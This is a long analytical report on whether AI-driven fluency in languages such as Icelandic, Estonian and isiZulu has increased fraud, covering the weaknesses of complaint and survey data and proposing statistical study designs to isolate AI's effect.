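Iceland, Latvia, Estonia and Japan attracted attention because fraud there rose. In other countries, software may have become fluent in the local language while fraud stayed flat, but such countries rarely make the news. These four cases would therefore exaggerate the usual effect of fluency even if their figures were perfect. A fairer test would choose languages by how much translation had improved, before looking at any fraud figures.

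| Case | Date of change | Outcome | Role of AI shown | Main rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 2018–19 | About six times as many cases at one bank | Police recognised typical errors of translation software, three years before ChatGPT | End of limits on transfers; fraud in English; local offenders |
| Latvia | Fluent calls from late 2022 | Losses up from €16 million in 2024 to €23.8 million in 2025 | None in the calls | Latvian speakers in Ukrainian call centres |
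| Estonia | 2025 | Losses about tripled, to €29 million | Phishing texts, websites and a deepfake video, but no known AI callers by early 2026 | Recruited Estonian speakers; weak payment controls; a few very large thefts |
| Japan | 2025 | 81.4% of 240 million scam emails analysed in May targeted Japanese speakers | Proofpoint credits AI but gives no comparison | A new phishing kit; a few large groups; a new way to profit from stolen accounts |

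## Victim surveys and fraud reports: what they record and what they miss

Estimates of how much fraud grew in Estonia in 2025 varied widely by source. Larger countries have more detailed statistics, which come from two kinds of source. Police, regulators and banks count the cases that victims report to them, while surveys ask a sample of the public about fraud and so also count victims who told nobody. To measure how AI's fluency affects fraud, researchers would want to know the language the fraudster used, the victim's first language and whether the fraudster used AI. The main sources contain very little information on any of these, and least on the language the fraudster used.

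### Complaints to American agencies

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes annual complaint totals by type of crime, age group, state and country, but not by language. One person can file several complaints, and giving an age is optional. The types of crime listed for 2025 add up to only about 768,000 of the 1,008,597 complaints, so the breakdown by type is also incomplete.

Some trends in these data are too steep for a rise in fraud alone to explain. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, almost seventeenfold, while romance fraud complaints from the same age group rose by half. Better-written phishing might explain some of the increase, but most of it more likely comes from a change in how people file complaints or how staff sort them.

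Consumer Sentinel is the FTC database behind the estimate that a shared language raises cross-border complaints by 85%. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Nearly 180 organisations contribute reports, including the FBI's complaint center, so the FBI and FTC totals overlap and can't be added together.

The FTC also records how fraudsters made contact. In 2025, people most often reported contact by text message, but they lost the most money, over $2 billion, to fraudsters who contacted them on social media. This helps to separate written fraud from phone calls, but the FTC doesn't publish which language the fraudster used. Since 2023, people have been able to report fraud by phone through an interpreter, and FTC staff enter these reports in English and note which language the caller spoke. But a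 Korean speaker may use Korean to report a fraud that took place entirely in English.

### Surveys of the public

The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over at home about crimes they experienced in the past year, so it can include crimes that victims never reported. The UK's statistics office, ONS, publishes new estimates every quarter. The survey excludes businesses, so it misses most business email fraud, and it also excludes people in care homes and student halls. The preliminary response rate for the year to March 2026 was 48%, according to ONS.

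The survey found 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. The increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which rose by 13% to 2.8 million cases. In this type of fraud, someone usually obtains a person's card or account details and uses them. Many of the victims may never have communicated with the offender, so the increase is poor evidence that language barriers are falling.

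One of Australia's two victim surveys includes data on victims' languages. *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports results from the Australian Institute of Criminology's yearly survey of computer users, which recruited 10,593 people from online panels. Of the 620 who mainly spoke a language other than English at home, 17.9% had been victims of online fraud in the past year, compared with 11.0% of the others. Their rates of malware and identity crime were about 1.3 times those of the other respondents, while their rate of fraud was 1.6 times as high. These comparisons do not adjust for age. Young adults report the most fraud, so age could explain part of the gap if speakers of other languages are younger on average.

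Language could explain the gap in two ways. Voce and Morgan mention fraudsters who pose as Chinese officials and threaten Mandarin speakers with arrest or deportation, a fraud that fluent Mandarin helps. They also mention people who struggle to check whether an official-looking email in English is genuine, and such an email may succeed because the victim's English is weak. The survey results do not include the fraudster's language, so we can't tell which is more common. In the phishing experiments, people with weaker English tended to ignore English emails, which makes it less likely that poor English accounts for most of the gap. However, those experiments did not cover phone calls or fake websites.

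The two Australian surveys also disagree about the trend. Voce and Morgan found that online fraud affected 9.7% of respondents in 2024 and 11.1% in 2025, after adjusting for differences between the samples. Over nearly the same period, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* reports that the share of people who experienced a scam fell from 3.1% to 2.7%. The bureau counts only selected types of scam, and members of online panels probably spend more time online than most people. These differences may explain why one survey finds four times as many victims as the other, but they don't readily explain the opposite trends. An effect of AI on fraud in a single language would be much harder to detect than a national trend.

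Surveys also find few victims of the frauds that depend most on language. About 50 of Voce and Morgan's respondents (0.5%) had fallen for a romance scam in the past year. At that rate, the 620 speakers of other languages would include about three victims.

International surveys could help because they put similar questions to people in many countries. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit organisation with corporate members, runs such surveys. A question about the fraudster's language would be especially useful because researchers could directly compare fraud in large and small languages. The comparison would still depend on who answers online surveys in each country and whether the translated question means the same thing everywhere.

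### Why reports and surveys diverge

The number of reports equals the number of frauds multiplied by the reporting rate, so reports can rise even when fraud does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100,000 frauds in each of two years, and that the share of victims who report them rises from 4% to 6%. Reports rise from 4,000 to 6,000, an increase of half. If the average loss stays the same, reported losses also rise by half. News coverage of AI scams could raise the reporting rate by making victims more aware of them, and anyone who looked only at the reports would think that AI had caused more fraud.

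The reporting rate also depends on which body receives the report. In Voce and Morgan's survey, 4.0% of fraud victims made an official report to Scamwatch, a government service, and 13.7% made one to police or their online portal. Contact with banks is more common. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Scams and card fraud on the rise* reports that 54% of scam victims in 2023–24 notified a bank or heard about the scam from one. For card fraud, the figure in the Bureau's *Personal Fraud* was 93%. Victims have good reason to call their bank, because it may refund them. ONS estimates that victims in England and Wales got a full refund in 2.1 million of the roughly 3 million frauds that involved a loss in the year to March 2025.

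Bank data are less affected by victims' reluctance to report, but the totals depend on which banks share their cases. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, passed about 1 million reports to the national fraud reporting service in the year to June 2026, 79% more than the year before. The ONS says this was mainly because UK Finance's members had become more engaged. Over the same period, the survey estimate rose by 11% and direct reports from victims by 15%. Some of the increase in direct reports came from improvements to the reporting system, which police relaunched in December 2025. Someone relying on the bank reports alone would think fraud had nearly doubled. Banks also see the payment but not the conversation that led to it, so they often can't know which language the fraudster used.

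Even a small change in the reporting rate can distort the trend in fraud reports. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Australian fraud victims who reported to police or the police portal rose from 12.5% to 13.7%, which could easily be due to chance. If the increase was real, reports would have risen by 25% while the share of people defrauded rose by 14%.

Researchers could correct for this by measuring the reporting rate every year, but for speakers of minority languages they would need very large surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 4% to 6%, a survey would need about 1,860 fraud victims each year. If 17.9% of people who speak another language at home are victims, researchers would have to interview about 10,400 such speakers a year, almost as many as the whole Australian sample.

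Estimates of unreported losses vary widely. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC estimates that Americans may have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, about 16 times what they reported to Consumer Sentinel.

The Consumer Federation of America's estimate implies a much lower multiple. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation puts the cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. Using a similar multiple for AI-enabled fraud makes sense only if victims who mention AI are as likely to complain as other victims, which nobody has established.

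The table compares what the main sources publish. "No" means the item is missing from the main published results, though the underlying records may contain it.

| Source | Who is counted | How often | Fraudster's language | Victim's language | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaint center | People and firms that complain | Yearly | No | No | Only whether the complaint mentions AI |
| FTC Consumer Sentinel | People who report to the FTC or a contributing organisation | Updated during the year | No | No, but staff note the language of interpreted phone reports | No |
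| Crime Survey for England and Wales | People aged 16 and over in households | Quarterly | No | No | No |
| Australian Cybercrime Survey | Computer users in online panels | Yearly | No | Main language at home | No |
| Australian Personal Fraud Survey | A sample of the general population | Yearly | No | No | No |
| UK Finance reports | Cases that member banks share | Quarterly, through ONS | No | No | No |

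### Victims who speak little English

Complaint data are probably weakest for people who can't easily complain in the country's main language. Fawn Ngo, a criminologist at the University of South Florida, became interested in this problem after giving an interview to a Vietnamese-language television network in California. Viewers phoned Ngo afterwards to describe how criminals had targeted them online, according to Dudley, who writes for the university.

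Ngo and colleagues then held focus groups with 24 adults in the United States who spoke limited English, 18 of them Spanish speakers and six Vietnamese speakers. Ngo reports in Scientific American's *Cybercrime Security Gap Leaves People Who Aren't Proficient in English Poorly Protected* that participants had encountered all nine kinds of cybercrime the researchers asked about. Over the previous 12 months, seven had had a computer virus, six had received a phishing email and six had learned that someone had hacked their financial account.

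The groups are too small to show how common these crimes are. Six out of 24 is 25%, but even if the researchers had chosen participants at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. Nearly everyone who uses email receives phishing, so most of the 18 who didn't report any had probably received some without recognising it. Surveys have the same weakness, because respondents can report only the frauds they have noticed.

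Ngo notes that in about 2023 the FBI's complaint form and the advice on its website were available only in English, and argues that the FBI's annual figures are therefore incomplete and inaccurate. By late 2025 the FBI was publishing some warnings in Chinese, including one about criminals who pose as Chinese police. Such warnings may help people avoid the fraud, but they do little to make the statistics more complete if victims still have to complain in English.

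Making it easier to complain in other languages would improve the data but also create a misleading trend. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agency opens its complaint form to Vietnamese speakers between the two years.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds against English speakers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who report | 4% | 4% |
| Reports from English speakers | 4,000 | 4,000 |
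| Frauds against Vietnamese speakers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who report | 1% | 4% |
| Reports from Vietnamese speakers | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a new reporting form causes reports from Vietnamese speakers to quadruple, although fraud against them has not changed. An analyst who didn't know about the form might conclude that fraudsters had started using AI to write Vietnamese. Comparing them with English speakers would make this error more convincing, because English speakers' reports stay flat.

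The FTC expanded its interpreting service in 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. According to American Community Media's *FTC Scales Language Barriers to Battle Scammers*, the new languages include Vietnamese, Korean, Hmong, Somali and Ukrainian, and the FTC can find interpreters for almost 200 languages. If reports from speakers of these languages rose in 2024, easier reporting and better machine translation would both be plausible causes.

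The FTC's records might help to show whether reports rose because reporting became easier or because fraudsters overcame the language barrier. If many of the new reports concern frauds from before 2023, those victims previously had no easy way to report. The same interpreters also take reports of identity theft, which often relies on leaked data and requires no conversation with the victim. If reports of identity theft and romance fraud from Vietnamese speakers rose by the same percentage, easier reporting would be the better explanation. If only reports of romance fraud rose, it would be more likely that fraudsters had learned to write Vietnamese or found someone who could.

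### Why victims rarely know whether AI was involved

A victim sees only the finished message, which could be identical whether a scam-compound worker wrote it, copied it from a playbook or pasted it from ChatGPT. People are most likely to notice AI when it works badly, for example when the lips in a video don't match the voice. As the technology improves, victims may therefore mention AI less often even as fraudsters use it more.

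The FBI's "AI Related" label depends entirely on what complainants mention. In 2025, 135 complaints about business email fraud (0.5%) had the label. If AI wrote at least 14% of the emails behind these complaints, as the Barracuda study estimated for such emails in general, then at most about one in 26 victims of those AI-written emails noticed and mentioned it. The two figures cover different sets of emails, so this is only a rough estimate, but the gap is large.

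The label can also overcount, because it would include someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading bot" even if the fraudster never used a language model. The FTC has taken action against companies that falsely promised their AI products would make customers money, so some complaints of this kind probably exist. They would be most common in investment fraud, which accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the labeled losses.

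That $632 million is only about 7% of all reported losses to investment fraud. The FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The interviews with scam-compound insiders make this plausible, but the low share can't confirm it, because the share would also be low if fraudsters rarely used AI.

Awareness of AI also differs between people. Of complainants aged 60 and over, 1.6% mentioned AI, compared with 2.4% of others. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it. Awareness will probably change over time too, so a rise in 2026 could just mean that more people had read about AI scams. The FBI began publishing the label for 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

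### Questions victims could answer

Victims usually know more about the language of a fraud than about the software behind it. Surveys and complaint forms could add four questions:

1. In which language did the person first write or speak to you, and did you use translation software to understand it?
2. Which language do you speak best, and how well do you know the language the person used?
3. Did the person sound like a native speaker, like a fluent foreigner or like someone who made many mistakes, or can't you judge?
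4. Which parts of the conversation took place in writing, and which in a live call?

Translation software matters because victims can use it to remove the language barrier themselves. A Finn whose phone automatically translates a fraudster's English message may remember it as written in Finnish.

The first two questions would help explain the high rate of fraud among Australians who speak another language at home. If most of the extra fraud was in English, the cause would more likely be victims' difficulty with English than fraudsters' command of other languages. The last two questions could have helped in Estonia, where officials said that recruits had made the calls better and that AI was partly responsible for better written messages. If victims had started rating the writing as native before they did so for the calls, software would be a more likely cause of the better writing.

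None of these answers would prove that a fraudster used AI, because hired speakers also sound native. The ratings may also be unreliable. Once victims know they were defrauded, some will remember mistakes they did not notice at the time, and others will insist that the language was perfect because that makes the loss less embarrassing. People who recognised a fraud and ignored it should answer the same questions. Otherwise the survey would miss the clumsy messages that failed and make fraudsters seem more fluent than they are.

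American agencies would need to agree on the wording, because the answers would be hard to combine if each agency chose its own definition of "native speaker". GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony by Congress's auditors, counts at least 13 federal agencies that work against scams, largely independently of one another.

New questions also can't show what fraudsters' language was like before ChatGPT, but old messages could. The FBI advises people who complain to keep the original emails and letters, and some complaints probably quote them. Researchers could collect messages in one language from before and after November 2022, remove the dates and ask native speakers to rate the writing. This would measure how much the writing had improved without relying on victims' memories, although only for frauds that someone had reported.

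## Study designs that could isolate the effect of AI

To estimate what fraudsters would have achieved without AI, researchers can compare languages, kinds of fraud or periods that differ in how much AI helped. They first need to know how much AI could help fraud in each language.

### An exposure score for each language

Exposure is how much fraud in a language stood to gain from a particular improvement in machine fluency. It is high if software got much better at writing the language and fraud groups had few speakers to hire. A simple score is

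E = G × (1 − H),

where G is the gain in the quality of machine-written text between two dates, and H, from 0 to 1, is how easily a group could already hire a speaker. The table uses invented numbers, with quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of language | Quality before | Quality after | G | H | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with speakers for hire in many countries | 85 | 95 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
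| Small and wealthy | 55 | 90 | 35 | 0.2 | 28 |
| Low-resource, with many speakers near local fraud groups | 30 | 45 | 15 | 0.8 | 3 |

Researchers should measure the gain in writing quality against the best translation software available at the time. Model release dates determine when the gain arrived, but ChatGPT's release can't serve as the date for every language because software reached the same quality at different times in different languages. In Icelandic, for example, much of the gain came in 2018 and 2019. Researchers should therefore test each major model in each language and record when the output first passed for a competent speaker's writing.

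Census and migration figures for countries with known call centres, and the wages that call centres offer speakers of each language, would measure H better than a count of all speakers, because a group needs people who will work where it operates for what it pays. The pay figures should date from before 2022, because language models may since have made speakers less valuable. Researchers should also publish the scores before they look at any fraud figures, so that they can't adjust the weights until the result looks good.

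### How well machines translate now

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translation systems on the same health-related sentences in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and added several language models in 2026. The scores below are for translation from English and measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the words and letter sequences match a professional translation.

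| Language | Better of Google and Microsoft, 2023 | Better of Google and Microsoft, 2026 | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Latin American) | 74.5 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Indonesian | 74.3 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| Swahili | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.6 |
| isiZulu | 53.4 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| Hausa | 52.5 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| Somali | 53.0 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| Amharic | 33.9 | 35.8 | 31.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | – | 47.9 | 49.1 |

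The scores are more reliable for tracking one language over time than for comparing languages, because grammar and spelling affect how easily a translation can match the reference. They barely changed over time. Among languages that at least one of the two services covered in 2023 and that are written with spaces between words, only Dari and Lingala gained more than three points. So if fraud in Swahili or isiZulu rose sharply after 2023, better sentence-by-sentence translation is an unlikely cause.

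The test probably understates what the newest models can do, because it used small versions of Gemini and Claude and ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. It also can't detect ChatGPT's ability to write in different emotional tones, which the scam-compound worker valued.

The scores are partly relevant to the Cambodian task scam whose members used ChatGPT to write Kinyarwanda and Swahili. GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model from that period, scored 45.1 in Kinyarwanda, and Google's translator scored 45.2 in 2025. In Swahili they scored 60.0 and 59.3. These scores are for translation from English, and the scammers were translating from Chinese, but any advantage ChatGPT gave them over the free translator probably came from something other than accuracy.

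Google's translations scored 53.6 into isiZulu and 68.4 from it. Bansal and colleagues rate the translations into English as usable in a health crisis, and those into isiZulu as borderline. A fraudster who relied on this software could understand an isiZulu speaker's replies much better than he could answer them. Sounding like a competent speaker also takes a better translation than being understood in an emergency.

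Automatic scores can mislead. Microsoft's score for Burmese rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026 on the measure in the table but fell by almost 4 on another, so the figures for the two years may not be on the same scale. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that COMET, a popular automatic measure, gave its highest score to the system that did worst on every other measure. It also found that no model was best in both languages, so researchers can't infer how well a model writes isiZulu from how well it writes Hausa. *North Small Translate* reports that even in better-resourced languages, the usual automatic measures no longer agree well with human judges.

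*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of WMT, an annual translation contest. It evaluated 60 systems, using human judges for half of the 30 language pairs. In Icelandic, the professional translation beat the best system by 20 points out of 100. In Russian, several systems ranked above the professional translation, though that translation may have been weak. Better models could therefore still have improved Icelandic translation a lot in 2025, but Russian translation only a little.

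G can't be found simply by subtracting one year's WMT scores from another's, because the organisers change the texts and deliberately made them harder in 2025. According to *In the Blind* (2026), judges in the 2026 contest marked 561,481 errors and graded each as major or minor, but did not record what kind of error it was. A fraud researcher would want to know the kind, because a victim may well notice a stiff greeting but may never notice a mistranslated detail. For 2026, WMT considered testing formal and informal voice and emotional style, which matter more in romance fraud (WMT, 2026).

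Researchers could measure G better with the translations that Bansal and colleagues collected and are releasing. Native speakers could rate the 2023 and 2026 versions in random order, without knowing which was which, and say whether a competent speaker could have written each one. Researchers would need to add chat messages, because sentences from medical journals are unlike the messages used in romance scams.

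### Are South African scams still in English?

IT-Online's *What scammers still can’t fake in isiZulu* (2026) predicts that the next scam message a South African receives will "almost certainly" be in English, and says machines are worst at the languages most South Africans speak. Nearly the same text appeared in Gadget's *SA languages make a great scam detector* (2026) under the byline of Anna Collard, an executive at KnowBe4. Neither version gives a count of scam messages by language, so the claim is an informed opinion from a company that sells anti-phishing training.

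The claim is plausible for mass messages, though poor machine-written isiZulu may not be the reason. English is the language of South African banking, and many people read it comfortably even if they speak another language at home. A message in isiZulu from a bank that normally writes in English could look suspicious. Fraudsters could also easily hire isiZulu speakers, since 15.1 million South Africans speak it at home. Collard concedes that scam centres in Johannesburg or Durban employ native speakers, against whom language gives no protection. If those centres still write in English, it is probably because English works.

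*South Africans’ street smarts blunt AI-enabled fraud* (Mawson, 2026) reports another explanation from a technology entrepreneur, who thinks low incomes and wariness about crime protect South Africans. The evidence is that South Africa accounts for under 1% of cases in a database of AI incidents, but it also has under 1% of the world's people, so this share is not unusually low.

Mobile networks could easily check the claim by taking a random sample of 300 scam texts that customers had reported and counting how many were in each language. If none were in isiZulu, we could be 95% confident that the true share among reported texts was below about 1%. A second sample from before 2022 would show whether the share had changed.

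IsiZulu would score low on exposure because machine translation into it has hardly improved and speakers are easy to hire. It is therefore a useful comparison language until software can write it well.

### Difference-in-differences

With exposure scores in hand, researchers could compare how fraud grew in languages with high and low exposure. The model is

log(Y_lt) = α_l + λ_t + β × E_l × Post_t + ε_lt.

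Y_lt is the amount lost to fraud in language l in month t. α_l captures permanent differences between languages, such as the number of speakers, and λ_t captures anything that changed fraud in all languages by the same percentage, such as a rise in the price of cryptocurrency. E_l is exposure, Post_t is 1 after the improvement and 0 before it, and ε_lt is the error term. β is the effect of interest.

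In this invented example, languages have either high exposure (E = 1) or low exposure (E = 0).

| | Losses before | Losses after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-exposure languages | 100 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Low-exposure languages | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |

The ratio of the two increases is 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, a relative increase of 20%, and β is the logarithm of 1.2, about 0.18. Losses in the high-exposure languages rose by 80%, but the comparison suggests that losses in those languages would have reached 150 without AI, so AI accounts for 30 of the extra 80.

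The logarithm matters when languages start with different levels of losses. If losses in the high-exposure languages had gone from 20 to 36 instead, they would have risen by only 16, compared with 50 in the low-exposure languages. But the growth factor would still be 1.8, and the relative increase would still be 20%.

For the 20% to be the effect of AI, several assumptions have to hold:

1. Without AI, losses would have grown by the same percentage in both groups. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups grew in parallel for several years before the improvement.
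2. AI had no effect in the low-exposure languages. If it actually raised losses there by 10%, they would otherwise have reached about 136, and the full effect in the high-exposure languages would be 32%.
3. Fraud didn't move from one group of languages to the other. If 10 of the 180 had moved from the low-exposure languages, the growth factors without that move would be 1.7 and 1.6, and the relative increase only 6%.
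4. The share of losses that victims report changed by the same percentage in both groups.

When software became fluent in different languages at different dates, researchers should compare each language only with languages in which software was not yet fluent. Fraud in the languages where software became fluent earlier may still be changing because of AI, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

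This design has a major advantage over experiments because it accounts for the alternatives to AI. Fraud groups in the comparison languages were free to hire speakers, buy templates and use older translation software. But the design isolates the effect of AI only if groups turned to these alternatives at the same pace in both sets of languages. That may not be true of Estonia, for example, where recruitment of speakers seems to have surged in a single year.

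### Live calls as a third comparison

Software could write fluently before it could hold a phone conversation, so researchers can use fraud by live call to remove the effect of causes that raised all fraud in a particular language. Suppose fraud by live call grew as follows, again with invented numbers.

| | High-exposure languages | Low-exposure languages | Ratio of growth factors |
|---|---|---|---|
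| Text-based fraud | 100 → 180 | 100 → 150 | 1.20 |
| Live calls | 100 → 165 | 100 → 150 | 1.10 |

Something other than AI, perhaps weaker bank checks, seems to have raised fraud in the high-exposure languages by 10%. Dividing 1.20 by 1.10 gives 1.09, so the estimated effect of AI on text-based fraud falls from 20% to 9%. The regression includes a fixed effect for each combination of language and month and for each combination of channel and month. This comparison, called a triple difference, assumes that other causes raise text-based and call-based fraud by the same percentage.

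That assumption would fail where new recruits work mainly on the phone. In Estonia in 2025, the triple difference could have been negative even if AI had made written fraud more effective, because recruited callers drove up phone losses. Many frauds also begin with a text and end with a call, so researchers would have to classify them by how the offender persuaded the victim to pay.

Synthetic speech biases the comparison once it can hold a live phone conversation in one of the languages, and the direction of the bias depends on which language it reaches first. If it increases calls in high-exposure languages, researchers will subtract part of AI's effect and get too small an estimate. If it reaches low-exposure languages such as English first and increases calls there by 10%, from 150 to 165, the ratio for calls becomes 1.00. The estimate then rises back to 20%, even though AI's effect on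 text-based fraud hasn't changed.

Researchers should therefore stop using calls in a language as a comparison once software can hold, say, a five-minute conversation that native speakers accept as human. Software will reach that point earlier in English than in most languages. TechCentral's *Lost in translation* (2026) reports that researchers and local vendors warn that imported voice agents misread South African accents and languages. The vendors have a product to sell, but if they are right, the comparison could remain useful for longer in isiZulu than in English. Cloned voices that only deliver a short instruction weaken the comparison less.

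### A gravity model followed over time

Grosz and Raval's estimate that a shared language raises complaints by 85% covers 2014 to 2021 as a whole. Estimating it separately for each year would show whether language has mattered less since ChatGPT. The model becomes

log E[C_ijt] = b_t × language_ij + η_ij + γ_it + δ_jt,

where C_ijt is the number of complaints in year t by people in country j about offenders in country i. η_ij absorbs everything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance or colonial history, so the model can only estimate how b_t changes from a base year such as 2021. γ_it absorbs whatever happens to offenders in one country in a given year, including police raids. δ_jt does the same for victims, and so removes changes in how willing they are to complain about fraud from anywhere.

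If AI lowered the language barrier, b_t should fall. A fall from 0.616 to 0.5 would reduce the effect of a shared language from 85% to 65%, and would mean that complaints between countries without a shared language had grown by 12% relative to those between countries that share one.

A change that small could be hard to detect. If two years' estimates were independent and each as precise as Grosz and Raval's estimate for all eight years, b_t would have to fall by about 0.24, reducing the effect from 85% to 45%, for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Single-year estimates would be less precise because they use fewer complaints, but comparing the same pairs over time should remove some of the noise.

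Hired speakers would also lower b_t. To separate their effect from that of AI, researchers could replace the yes-or-no language term with the quality of machine translation between each pair's languages. If AI was the cause, complaints should have grown most where translation improved most. Offenders who now pass as local businesses would still distort the estimate.

### Language groups within one country

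Researchers could extend the comparison between Estonian and Russian speakers to other countries whose language groups share the same banks and police. South Africa has more languages to compare. Besides the isiZulu and English speakers, 10.1 million people speak isiXhosa at home, 6.6 million speak Afrikaans and 6.2 million speak Sepedi. If software can write good isiZulu before it can write good Sepedi, fraud should increase among isiZulu speakers first.

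The groups need to be similar in other ways, or at least to change in similar ways. For example, a new pension payment would attract fraudsters to whichever group is older. Bilingual people also complicate the comparison, because an isiZulu speaker's loss to an English message is not evidence about fraud in isiZulu.

### Releases, outages and blocks

If fraudsters rely on a model, their behaviour should change soon after they gain or lose access to it. A release that makes the model much better in one language but not in neighbouring ones would be a good test. But most releases make models slightly better in many languages, and fraudsters may take months to adopt them, so any change in fraud would be gradual and hard to date.

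An unplanned ChatGPT outage could show how much scammers depend on that particular service. Scammers who need it to understand a victim's message should reply more slowly while it is down, and those who speak the victim's language should not. Messaging platforms could measure this within hours, though scammers may switch to a free translator within minutes. A long block would reveal more about how many victims and how much money scammers lose without ChatGPT, but only if it worked where the scammers are. Scam-compound workers already use VPNs to reach ChatGPT, so a national block might have little effect.

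*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) is a partial timing study. It analysed messaging scams that people posted on Reddit and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in those that ask for a reply. ChatGPT was released in that period, but the paper acknowledges that phishing kits also became more widely available. Kits mainly help with scams that need a click, so they are a weaker explanation for the rise in scams that ask for a reply. But the paper doesn't compare languages, so it can't attribute the rise to AI. The rise may also reflect more people posting scams on Reddit.

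Researchers could collect new data with decoys. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system in which a language model poses as a potential victim and chats with scammers. The system received messages in Chinese as well as English. One scammer sent it what looks like an instruction meant for a language model, "please improve this sentence". Others used "alaye", a codeword Nigerian scammers use to recognise each other, which gives researchers a clue to where an offender comes from.

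Collard suggests that people switch to their home language when a supposed bank employee phones, because a distant scammer will struggle. Researchers could also adapt this advice into an experiment in which decoys switch from English to isiZulu at a random point in a written chat. They could then record how many scammers carried on, how long they took to reply and how native speakers rated their replies. Repeating this every few months would show when the language barrier fell, though not how much money anyone lost.

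### Rival causes and how to check them

Each of these designs could mistake something else for AI. The table gives a check for each of the main risks.

| Risk | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited speakers | A group hires speakers just as software improves | Track job advertisements and pay by language; see whether calls rise before or more than texts |
| Translated kits | One good template produces millions of messages | Analyse messages from each kit separately; compare scams that need a reply with those that need a click |
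| Payment changes | Faster transfers make one country more profitable | Compare language groups that use the same banks; analyse each payment method separately |
| Police raids | A raid cuts fraud in the languages one centre used | Leave out the months around known raids; see whether other groups' fraud in the same language changed |
| Displacement | Groups move workers between languages | Add up losses across all the languages the same groups use |
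| Changes in reporting | A new form or publicity brings in more complaints | Use bank records or surveys; see whether reports of other crimes through the same form rose too |
| Few languages | One or two gangs determine the result | Repeat the analysis without each language in turn |

Fluency should not affect thefts that need no conversation, such as the use of leaked card details, so these can serve as a control outcome. If card theft also rose by 20% more in high-exposure languages, the cause would probably be a data leak, better reporting or weaker bank security. If it grew equally in both groups, those explanations would become less likely.

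The control fraud has to respond to the economy as the fraud under study does. Raval and Rosenbaum's *The Cyclicality of Fraud* compared American complaints with local changes in employment. Complaints about investment scams rose when employment was strong, while those about identity theft rose when it was weak. If high-exposure countries had a boom, investment fraud would rise there and identity theft would fall, and the gap between them could look like the effect of AI. Adding local employment to the model would help, as would a second control, such as phone fraud in a language that software can't yet speak.

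The shortage of languages is harder to fix. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels "high exposure" and "low exposure" among the languages and see how often a random split gives as large an effect as the real one. With three languages in each group, there are only 20 possible splits, so even if the real one gave the largest effect, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 20. With five in each group, there are 252 splits, and the chance would fall to 1 in 252.

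Unrelated events also make fraud grow at different rates across languages. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 in logs, an invented but fairly modest figure that puts about two thirds of languages within roughly 30% of the average. Researchers would then need about 43 languages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative increase of 20%. Hardly any source of fraud data covers so many. A tripling, like the one in Estonia's losses, would be detectable with only a handful. Comparisons between languages can therefore reveal or rule out a very large effect of AI much sooner than a moderate one.

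### What existing data would allow

| Design | Data needed | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences across languages | Exposure scores, and monthly losses or messages by language from before 2022 onwards | For messages, with email security companies' archives; for losses, only by treating a country as a language |
| Text compared with live calls | The same, divided by how the offender persuaded the victim | Mostly needs new collection |
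| Gravity model over time | Yearly complaints for each pair of countries | Yes, with the FTC's records |
| Language groups within one country | Losses by the victim's first language and the language of the fraud | Needs new collection |
| Releases, outages and blocks | Daily or hourly messages and replies, with dates of access to models | For messaging platforms, yes; outside researchers would need decoys |

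The gravity model is the best place to start because the FTC already has the complaints, its economists have built the model, and four more years of data have accumulated since their study. A null result would be hard to interpret because the yearly estimates may be imprecise, but the FTC could learn within months whether the effect of a shared language had fallen sharply.

Small countries could also recover some missing data from old cases. Estonian police, for example, could take a random sample of reports from 2022 to 2026 and record the language of each fraud and whether it took place by text or phone. Even a few hundred reports a year could show whether fraud in written Estonian grew before the wave of fluent calls.

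Setting up decoys is the most urgent of the new data collection efforts. Decoys need to be running before software can write a language well, because researchers cannot record afterwards how scammers operated without that software. It is already too late to do this for Spanish, but there may still be time for isiZulu.
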